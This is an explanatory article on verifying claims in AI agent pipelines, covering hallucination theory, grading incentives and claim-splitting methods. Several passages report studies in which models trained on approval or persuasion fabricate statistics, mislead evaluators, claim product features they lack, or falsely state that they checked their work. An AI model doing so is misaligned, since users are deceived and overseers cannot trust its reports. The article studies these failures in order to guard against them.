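# Telling true content from plausible content in AI agent systems: how to verify it, and what happens without verification

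## Agents, pipelines and the claims they produce

An AI agent is software in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, works through a task by taking actions as well as writing text. It can search the web, open files, run calculations and send messages, and it describes the results in ordinary prose. Developers use agents to write code, answer customers and do research, and they often connect several so that one works from text another wrote. People may supervise very little of this. Some of the agents' statements are false, and the false ones usually look much like the true ones. Verifying an agent's output means finding out which statements are true before a person or another program relies on them.

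### From predicting words to taking actions

A language model continues a passage of text by splitting it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computing a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the passage and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Developers train the model by adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit an enormous body of existing writing. If the passage ends with "Revenue for the year rose by", the model will probably continue with a percentage, because company reports usually do. It does this without checking the company's accounts. If the accounts are part of the input, they shift the probabilities towards the right figure, often decisively, but the model is still predicting. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a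 guide from the US standards agency, such prediction can produce accurate and consistent text, but also text that is inaccurate or contradicts itself.

A model becomes an agent when developers surround it with scaffolding, which is software that lets it act. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a search function and the words to search for. The scaffolding runs the search and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the task is finished or a limit stops it. The functions that the model can call this way are the agent's tools. Its memory is text that the scaffolding stores outside the model and brings back later, since the model retains nothing between calls. Willison (2025), a software developer, credits Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic with the summary "Agents are models using tools in a loop". The US government's *Request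 for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (NIST, 2026) similarly describes an agent as at least one generative model plus scaffolding that equips it with tools. Larger systems have several sub-agents and software to coordinate them.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop formally. The environment has a true state *s*, which the agent cannot observe directly, so the agent works from a "belief state" *b*, its current picture of the environment. ("Belief" here means stored information and implies nothing about a mind.) From *b* and the goal the agent generates a plan, and from the plan an action, usually a call to a tool. The action may change *s*. The agent then receives an observation *o*, a partial view of the new state, and writes the action and the observation to memory. It computes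 the next *b* from all of this and from any score the environment returns. The agent therefore gets information about the environment only from these observations and scores. If it opened the wrong document, or the tool returned half a table, *b* is wrong and every later plan is based on that error. Lin and colleagues stress that errors can arise at any step of the loop, long before the agent writes its final text.

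### Joining agents together

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes workflows, in which fixed code sets the order of the steps, from agents in the strict sense, in which the model chooses the next step. The simplest workflow is a chain, in which each model call processes the previous call's output. The developer can put a programmatic check, called a "gate", between two steps. In a looser arrangement, a central model divides the task, sends the parts to other models and combines their results.

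A handoff is the point where one model's output becomes another model's input. In the documentation for its agent-building toolkit, OpenAI uses the word only for cases where one agent passes control of the task to another. It uses "agent-as-tool" for cases where a lead agent calls a specialist and gets an answer back. The wider sense is more useful for verification because false text can pass between agents in both cases. A gate is any check at a handoff that can stop or correct a claim before the next agent uses it.

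OpenAI's own illustration is a financial analysis, with one agent on the wider economy, one on the company and one on quantitative signals. A smaller version is enough to show the problem. A researcher agent reads the annual filings of Northfield Pumps, an imaginary manufacturer, and writes notes. An analyst agent takes the figures from the notes and computes the changes from year to year. A writer agent turns notes and calculations into a short report for investors, and a reviewer agent reads the report and approves it or sends it back. Revenue is $400 million in Northfield's 2024 filing and $460 million in its 2025 filing. The finished report contains this passage:

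> Northfield's revenue reached $460 million in 2025, according to its annual filing, up 15% from the previous year. We checked all figures against the audited accounts.

### Four kinds of claim

A claim is a single statement in an agent's output that can be true or false. The two sentences about Northfield contain at least four claims, and verifying each one requires different evidence.

| Kind of claim | In the Northfield report | What settles it |
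|---|---|---|
| About the world | Northfield's revenue in 2025 was $460 million | What the company actually earned from sales |
| About a source | That figure appears in the annual filing | The text of the filing |
| About the agent's own actions | The agents checked all figures against the audited accounts | The record of what the agents did |
| Derived by calculation or argument | Revenue rose by 15% | The two revenue figures and the sum (460 − 400) / 400 = 0.15 |

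A claim about the world and a claim about its source look almost identical on the page, so a reader can easily mistake proof of one for proof of the other. Companies sometimes misstate their revenue and correct it a year later. When that happens, "the filing gives $460 million" is still true, but "revenue was $460 million" was false all along.

Claims about the agent's own actions, such as "we checked all figures", are factual statements, but they are easy to skip because they read like formalities. Research on Northfield can't show whether this one is true. The evidence is in the trajectory, the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. If no tool call opened the audited accounts, the claim is false, even if every figure in the report is right.

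A derived claim depends on both its inputs and the step from those inputs to the result. The analyst agent can do the arithmetic correctly on a wrong number. Some derived claims rest on an argument instead of arithmetic. For "Northfield can therefore afford its dividend", a checker has to examine the premises and then whether the conclusion follows from them.

### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

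A factual error is a false claim about the world, while a faithfulness error is a claim that contradicts or goes beyond the evidence the agent received. An agent can make either error without making the other.

Suppose Northfield recorded $30 million in revenue from orders it never shipped, so its true revenue was $430 million rather than the $460 million in its filing. The researcher agent copied the filing's figure accurately, and the other agents repeated it. Every agent was faithful to its evidence, but the report contains a factual error. Now suppose the writer agent adds "driven by strong demand in Europe", though neither the notes nor the calculations mention Europe. This is a faithfulness error, but it may not be a factual error, because European demand may have been the reason.

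Whether a lucky sentence like that counts as an error depends on the definition. The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) classes a correct statement as a hallucination if nothing in the model's training data supports it, on the ground that the model's reasoning has failed at a basic level even though the output is right. The same rule makes sense for a pipeline, with the pipeline's evidence in place of the training data. An investor reading about European demand cannot tell a lucky sentence from one the evidence supports, and the next unsupported sentence may be false.

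Researchers usually call plausible but false or unsupported output "hallucination", and the term covers both sorts of error. The rest of the vocabulary is unsettled. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides factual hallucinations into contradictions of established knowledge and fabrications. *HAD* (2025), a paper on models that detect hallucinations, extends faithfulness to cover output that ignores its instructions (such as a summary that runs too long) and output that contradicts itself. NIST prefers "confabulation" and uses it for false content, departures from the input and self-contradiction. Other authors sort errors into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", which partly overlaps with the division into faithfulness and factuality. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the overlap as a sign that researchers are still working out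 the categories. Two published hallucination rates may therefore count different things, so anyone comparing them has to check the definitions first.

### Fabrication without intent

Suppose the investors' template has a line for the number of employees, and the researcher's notes don't give that number. A language model that has to complete the sentence "Northfield employs about" will very likely supply a figure, perhaps 1,200. That figure is plausible, meaning that it resembles a true statement of this kind, whether or not it is true. It is also a fabrication, meaning content stated as fact with no evidence behind it.

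Nobody lied in this story. NIST calls such output a natural result of how generative models work, since they approximate the statistical distribution of their training text. In that text, a number normally follows "employs about". *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) explains this with a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar has to keep track of what they believe is true in order to hide it, while someone who is indifferent to the truth does not. Frankfurt's term for indifferent speech is "bullshit". DeVilling puts model fabrication in this category and calls the indifference structural, meaning that it is a property of the process that generates the text and requires no deceiver.

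*Machine Bullshit* (2025) starts from the same passage but treats AI systems as agents capable of bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, while DeVilling avoids crediting them with intentions. NIST records in a footnote the complaint that "hallucination" and "fabrication" both make the software sound human. The complaint is fair, though no neutral word has replaced them. Someone checking the Northfield report doesn't need to settle the philosophical question, because the employee count has no evidence behind it on either view. But the checker should stop looking for signs of dishonesty, because the same process produced the invented 1,200 and the correct $460 million, and both read the same way.

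### What a checker needs

A checker is any person, program or model that accepts or rejects a claim. The reviewer agent, an accountant who reads the draft, and a ten-line script that recomputes the percentages are all checkers. A language model used as a checker is called a judge.

Checkers make two kinds of mistakes. A false accept is a false claim that the checker approves, as when the reviewer accepts 1,200 employees although Northfield has 700. A false alarm is a true claim that the checker rejects, as when the reviewer sends back the 15% because it has misread the 2024 figure. Neither error rate means much alone, because a reviewer that rejected every report would have no false accepts but would be useless.

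Ground truth is the fact, record or proof that settles whether a claim is true. Developers sometimes use the phrase more loosely. In Anthropic's guide, it means what an agent gets back from its environment at each step, such as the result of a tool call or of running code. Such results settle some claims. If the agent says it saved a file, a listing of the folder is ground truth for that claim. But if a web search returns a page with Northfield's revenue on it, the result shows only that the page contains the figure, not that the figure is right.

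To get from a claim to its ground truth, a checker needs provenance, the record of where the claim came from and what evidence supports it. For the $460 million figure, a good record would identify the filing, the page, the line of the income statement and the tool call that fetched the document. A claim with good provenance can still be false, but a checker can find this out in a minute or two. With only the bare number, the checker would have to redo the research.

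### Why a consistent report can be false

Reviewer agents often work with much less than this. In the *Financial Research Agent Example*, sample code for OpenAI's toolkit, a final verifier agent checks the report for obvious inconsistencies or missing sources. Such a review is worth having and takes little effort, but it cannot establish that the report is true.

Suppose a second version of the Northfield report said that revenue rose 20%, from $400 million to $480 million, and was otherwise identical to the first. The arithmetic works in both versions, the prose is equally good, and both cite the annual filing, but at most one of them can be true. A reviewer that checks only style and internal consistency has no grounds for approving one and rejecting the other, and if it approves both, it has approved at least one false report.

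Checking a report for consistency can show that it contains an error, but not that it is correct. If the report had revenue going from $400 million to $460 million and called that a rise of 20%, the reviewer could catch the mistake without opening the filing. *HAD* classes internal contradictions among the errors that can be identified without outside facts. In this example, though, the reviewer would still have to look outside the report to find out which of the three numbers is wrong. Similarly, the reviewer can see from the report whether a sentence has a citation, but has to read the cited page to know whether it supports the sentence.

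However, a reviewer built on a language model also has information from its training text, so it might well object to a claim that a pump manufacturer has revenue of $460 billion. It would then be comparing the claim with information from outside the report, and its objection would be only as reliable as that information.

Giving the reviewer the researcher's notes helps more. It can then see that the notes never mention Europe and send back the sentence about European demand. It still cannot catch a mistake in the notes themselves. If the researcher agent had copied its revenue figure from the wrong column of the filing, the analyst would have correctly computed a percentage from the wrong number, the writer would have reported it, and the reviewer would have found that the report matched the notes. A false claim can survive several agents this way, so a person or program has to check the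 notes against the filing.

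## Why plausible text is not reliably true

A language model's training encourages errors like the invented headcount of 1,200 employees in the Northfield report. The first stage, pretraining, fits the model's predictions to existing text and produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it follows instructions and answers questions helpfully. Pretraining leads to plausible errors for statistical reasons. Post-training removes many of them, but some common ways of grading and rewarding models hinder this.

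### What pretraining rewards

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in its training documents by lowering a measure of its prediction error. The usual measure, cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log *q*(*x*) over the documents, where *q*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to document *x*. The formula has no term for truth, so a true sentence affects the loss only because it occurs in the text.

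Truth still indirectly influences what the model predicts. The training text names Paris as the capital of France many thousands of times, so the most likely continuation is also the true one. When a fact is rare in the training text, the model can learn what kind of answer fits without learning the answer itself. For example, it can learn that the number after "Northfield employs about" is usually round, and that a pump manufacturer like Northfield is more likely to have 1,200 employees than twelve. Learning these patterns lowers the loss, but it also makes false completions look more like true ones.

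*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a named person who ate a tuna sandwich at a named restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but if a program uses the same probabilities to write whole sentences like this, nearly all of them will be false.

### From writing statements to classifying them

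In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" explains plausible but false statements by relating two tasks, writing a valid statement and classifying a given statement as valid or invalid. Writing is the harder task in the sense that a model that often misclassifies statements must also often write invalid ones, provided that its probabilities match the training text well enough.

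The proof starts from a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. It assumes that the training text comes from a distribution *p* that contains no errors. This assumption favours the model, since real training text contains many errors. The generation error is the total probability that the model assigns to the statements in *E*.

The classification test is a made-up exam. Half of its items come from *p* and are therefore valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a statement valid if *q*(*x*) is greater than 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The classification error is the share of items that get the wrong label. For any language model and any error-free distribution *p*, the theorem is:

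> generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term δ measures one kind of mismatch between the model and the training distribution. For all the statements above the threshold of 1/|*E*|, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total probability under *p*.

The classifier can make a mistake by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. An accepted error appears in the exam with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model writes it with probability above 1/|*E*|. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

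Let *w* be the total probability of the rejected valid statements under *p*. They add *w*/2 to the classification error. By the definition of δ, the model gives a total probability of at least *w* − δ to everything below the threshold. Valid statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because there are at most |*V*| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest, at least *w* − δ − |*V*|/|*E*|, must fall on errors. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

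The bound can be nearly tight, as with birthdays. Suppose the statements are the 365 possible birthdays of one person whose birthday is not in the model's training data. One statement is valid and 364 are errors. The model has no reason to favor any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid. Its only mistake is the true date, which makes up half the exam, so the classification error is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem therefore gives a generation error of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is the same to two decimal places.

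The theorem says much about real models only if δ is usually small, and Kalai and colleagues show why pretraining tends to keep it small. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, multiplying all their probabilities by one suitable factor would lower the loss. Once training reaches a minimum, no such rescaling can lower the loss, so δ should be small. A small δ is a weak form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains 30% of the time when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the base model was well calibrated and the model was less so after further training.

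The bound doesn't make every kind of error likely. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so the classification error is low and the generation error can be low too. A model can still make errors on a task with a clear rule if it represents that rule badly. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, probably in part because it processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and correctly answers 1.

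### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't seen. To estimate how often a model will need a birthday it hasn't seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. By this method, if a fifth of the birds a naturalist has counted belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly one in five.

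Take 100 million training examples, each stating someone's birthday, and let 20 million of them concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data. The share of examples that are one-offs, the singleton rate *s*, is 20%. By Turing's estimate, about a fifth of further birthday statements from the same distribution would concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated base model states birthdays for such people about as often as the training distribution does, and it has to guess the dates. With probability at least 99%, the result is:

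> generation error ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here |*E*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and *N* is the number of training examples. With 364 wrong dates per person and *N* = 100 million, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ. The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, picked uniformly at random and independently of all the others, so reasoning cannot recover an answer that is missing from the training data.

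Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for such examples. A calibrated model will say "I don't know" about as often as the training text contains it, and guess the rest of the time. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the data and guesses uniformly on the remaining questions. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the bound cannot be improved much.

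Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version for models that write without a prompt and never abstain. In their version, the error rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus the model's miscalibration, minus 300 times the ratio of true facts to possible false ones, minus 7/√*n*, where *n* is the number of training documents. This bound holds with at least 99% probability if the documents are independent and free of errors, each contains at most one such fact, and the facts missing from the data are, on average, equally likely to be true. If half of all sentences about people's lunches occur just once, a calibrated model should be wrong about roughly half of the lunches it describes.

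Northfield's headcount is a similar case, since a small manufacturer might publish the figure once a year in a single document. Invented citations, among the best-known hallucinations, are harder to explain this way. Publications appear on authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers, so their singleton rate should be low, and Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason why a model has to invent citations. The later work suggests that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

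### Why grading makes guessing pay

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions for comparing models, typically awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If the model's best answer has a probability *c* of being right, guessing scores *c* points on average, so it raises the expected score even when *c* is 0.01. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit.

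Developers use these scores to choose training data, methods and models, so they affect what users get. In a revised version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred o4-mini.

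This argument about incentives shows that guessing raises scores, but not how much of any model's guessing results from that incentive. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

### A penalty that matches the required confidence

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let *t* be the confidence that a model should have before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the answer has a probability *c* of being right, the expected score from giving it is:

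> *c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering pays when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) turns the condition into *c*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *c*)*t*, which simplifies to *c* > *t*. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and the expected score is *c* − 3(1 − *c*) = 4*c* − 3. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
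|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Some Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues propose two additions: stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it, and building the penalty into the main benchmarks, since developers can easily ignore a separate hallucination test.

The 2026 paper reports a test of this on four leading models from late 2025, along with a simple method for reducing errors. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, although its scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for errors, the method raised Gemini's score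 from 0.46 to 0.55, and it improved the other three models' scores too.

The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but without the consistency check, all four scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. A developer who tells an agent to answer only when it is 90% sure can therefore expect fewer guesses, but can't assume that nine in ten of the remaining answers are right.

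### When training rewards approval

Right-or-wrong grading at least gives a wrong answer no points. Human approval is a less reliable training signal because people sometimes approve of false statements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to raise the predicted rating. If the raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, training may make answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

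In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect on two tasks, using small models with about seven billion parameters. In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model built for this task and another with a reward model built from general user preferences. In the second task, a model wrote short programs and was rewarded for passing two simple tests. These tests stood in for human judgement, because people in a pilot study had used about two tests to check each program.

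They then recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each argument, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% |
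| Story questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll identify a serious weakness in the experiment, which they found in its code. The software cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the answer was missing from the remaining text, and the reward models received no story at all. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to be right, but it can still learn to be persuasive. Chandna and colleagues reran the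 version with general preferences, using a newer model and full stories, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. They also accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

Their objection greatly weakens the experiment as evidence about ordinary RLHF, but a badly designed agent pipeline can have the same fault. A reviewer agent that reads Northfield's draft without the filing is like a reward model that was not given the story. If a developer trains the writer agent on that reviewer's approval, the reward does not favour the true revenue figure over a convincing false one.

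*Machine Bullshit* includes an experiment in which the model did have the relevant information. A small Llama model acted as a shopping assistant, and the researchers controlled what it was told about a feature the customer wanted. The customer could see only the price. When the assistant's information left open whether the product had the feature, it claimed that the product did in 20.9% of cases before training for immediate user satisfaction and in 84.5% afterwards. When its information showed that the product lacked the feature, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The probabilities the model gave to the possible answers changed much less than its claims did, so the training mainly altered what the model told customers.

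Training a model to persuade can also lead it to fabricate claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained a model with a reward that depended only on how far it shifted a receiver's belief. On test cases named after the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, the model initially made about one fabricated claim per conversation with a stubborn receiver, and more than six after 100 training steps.

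These rewards left out truth or measured it badly, and the models were small. Training on approval can also improve accuracy when raters can recognise errors. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which RLHF reduced hallucinations, including repeating conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A rising approval rate doesn't show what the raters could check, so anyone who trains an agent on approval needs to find that out.

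### What the theorems leave open

The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* suggests a stronger conclusion than the theorem supports. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading it as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Their bound and the later one apply to base models that match their training text closely, and post-training can move a model away from that text. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know" does not hallucinate.

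In the birthday example, suppose "I don't know" is added to the valid statements. A model that always gives this reply avoids errors by being badly calibrated. It puts all its probability on a reply that has none under the training distribution *p*, which always states the date, so δ is 1. The right-hand side of the theorem becomes 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is below zero, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

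A useful system has to abstain selectively, which requires some information about its own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found such information, in the form of signals of accuracy, both in models' replies to questions about their own answers and in their internal activity. In the consistency check on SimpleQA, disagreement between two answers identified many of the wrong ones. Models can sometimes recognise a true statement that they would have failed to produce, which matters for their use as judges. A model that can search the web may find a fact that its training data lack, but ordinary grading still rewards a guess when the search fails.

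### How current models score without search

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tests how much of this potential current models realise. Its factual questions cover business, law, health, science, software engineering and the humanities. The net score runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and abstentions count as zero. In the penalty formula, this corresponds to a penalty of 1 and a required confidence of 50%.

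When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, even the best models scored slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. Artificial Analysis later reported scores of 44 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the original test. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 leads this version with 67. GPT-6.2 Astra is not in the top three for net score, accuracy or hallucination rate.

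Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score of 67 implies that about 12% of its responses are wrong and the remaining 9% or so are abstentions or partial answers. So when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time. About one in eight of the answers it commits to is false.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, almost always abstain or give a partial answer when they lack the right one. At their best settings, both have a hallucination rate of 4%, which Artificial Analysis defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct. Fewer than 4% of all their responses are therefore wrong, but they leave many questions unanswered or only partly answered. Since the top three net scores all belong to versions of Fable 5.2, these Gemini settings can have answered at most about two-thirds of the questions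 correctly.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge, either. The next-lowest result, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, and a program that always abstained would score 0%. Whether Fable's behaviour or Gemini's is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. The test's net score lets one true answer cancel one false answer, so a model raises its expected score by stating a figure that is only 55% likely to be right. That rule may be sensible for a quiz, but an investor deciding whether to buy Northfield's shares would probably prefer no figure to one that unreliable.

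## Deciding what evidence each claim needs

Before checking an agent's output, somebody has to divide it into single claims and name the evidence that would settle each one. The two sentences about Northfield are short enough to divide by hand. For longer texts, developers usually have a language model do this, and the model can divide the text incorrectly.

### Splitting text into claims

A single verdict on a whole answer can miss one unsupported figure among many supported ones, so *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for financial questions, checks each claim separately. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes the same problem within a sentence. If a sentence has three parts and the evidence strongly supports two but contradicts the third, the support can outweigh the contradiction, and the checker approves all three. *CREDENCE* instead scores each part separately and rejects the sentence if the evidence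 refutes any of them.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the method that later work builds on in *FActScore*. They asked models for biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" (short sentences with one piece of information each) and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported. ChatGPT scored 58% overall. Its sentences averaged 4.4 atomic facts, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

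The score measures support from a chosen source, which is not quite the same as truth. Using it also means assuming that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that the source contains no contradictions and that all facts matter equally. The last assumption would fail for Northfield, because a wrong revenue figure matters more than a wrong office address but would lower the score by the same amount. Omissions don't lower the score, so a report that left out every piece of bad news could score 100%.

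SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) starts from FActScore's splitting instructions and adds a step that rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. A language model then searches the web for evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) reproduced this search in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. In their version, the model wrote five queries per claim, refining them as it went, and kept the top three results from each.

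*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) presents a current successor. Its model reads each sentence together with the question and the two sentences on either side. It decides whether the sentence contains anything checkable, rewrites that part to stand alone, and notes relations such as cause, time order and attribution before splitting it into claims. Training rewarded splits that led a separate fact-checking model to the right verdict. The model averages about 8 claims per text, against 23 for FActScore's method. Its claims also lead to better verdicts, scoring 71.75% against 65.51% on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives supported and unsupported texts equal weight.

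*MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims into parts brought no consistent gain in accuracy, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) suggests that splitting helps when each part has its own evidence. On one dataset, the F1 score rose by 0.06 with separate evidence for each part, but barely changed when all the parts shared the evidence for the whole claim. On another, splitting without matched evidence lowered the score by 0.07. For Northfield, splitting should therefore help if the revenue figure is checked against the filing and the percentage with a calculator. It will probably help little if a judge rereads the same notes for each part.

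### How splitting goes wrong

A language model asked to extract claims from a report may correct them without noting the change, and the checker then approves a statement that isn't in the report. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) therefore tells its extractor to copy claims exactly, even implausible or contradictory ones.

Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson note that "California implemented a plastic bag ban" could yield the claim that California exists. According to *Molecular Facts* (2024), different methods extract between 20 and 33 claims from an average biography. Readers therefore learn little from a statement such as "95% of the claims are supported" unless they know how the splitter works. Adding "Northfield is a company" to the list would raise the percentage without making the report more reliable.

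Losing context is a more serious failure. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. If the splitter extracts only "John Smith supports government regulations", a search may find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker will reject a true statement. Lost context can also lead the checker to accept a false one. If "Revenue from pump repairs fell 3%" becomes "revenue fell 3%", the checker may find support for it in another year's filing.

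Such gaps are hard to see by reading the claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors inspected 410 extracted claims by hand and judged that only 13 needed more context. When Metropolitansky and Larson restored the missing context and searched again, the verdict changed for 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the splitting method and the search engine. The two results come from different texts and methods, but they suggest that a checker can find the wrong evidence for a claim that looks complete. *DeepFact* (2026), a system for checking research reports, takes a claim's context from the whole report instead of a few neighbouring sentences.

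Some sentences are too vague to test. "Northfield's sales are growing" could refer to orders or deliveries, and to the last quarter or the last five years. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) point out that rewriting a claim to stand alone doesn't fix its period, population or measure. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's splitter, sets a sentence aside if readers would probably disagree about its meaning. That is sensible for a splitter, but a pipeline that still publishes those sentences lets vague statements through without checking them. The pipeline should send each one back to the writer agent for a precise version, and cut it if none arrives.

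True claims can add up to a false story. Suppose Northfield lost its largest customer in March and raised its prices in June to make up for the lost income. A report that mentions the price rise first, without dates, suggests that the higher prices drove the customer away. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built 1,303 test cases by reordering the events in summaries of books and television episodes. They measured how often a checker rated a true summary above a reordered one, where guessing would score 50%. FActScore's method, which tests each fact separately, scored 50.45%. The best result, 64.23%, came from GPT-4o mini reading the whole text. Newer models may well do better at that, but testing each fact separately can't detect the reordering, since every fact is still true.

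Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that models can write paragraphs that combine true facts about several people as if they described one person, even when not prompted to deceive. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between models, true facts could also become misleading when caveats and counterevidence were lost. Kekatos and colleagues found no criterion in the 121 works they examined that guarantees splitting preserves truth.

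The list of claims should also include the relations between facts, such as "the price rise came before the customer left" or "both filings concern the same Northfield," because a checker can test these too. After the separate claims have passed, somebody should read the whole report against the evidence to look for what is missing.

### Matching each claim to its evidence

Once the claims are listed, each one needs a type that determines how to check it. In *FinGround*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) use six types for company filings: numerical, temporal, comparative, regulatory, computational, and claims about an entity's attributes. For a computational claim, a program finds the formula, fetches the inputs from the tables and recomputes the result. They report that detectors that treat all claims alike miss 43% of computational errors. Removing the types from their own system roughly doubled the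 share of contradicted or unverifiable claims in its answers on all three test sets.

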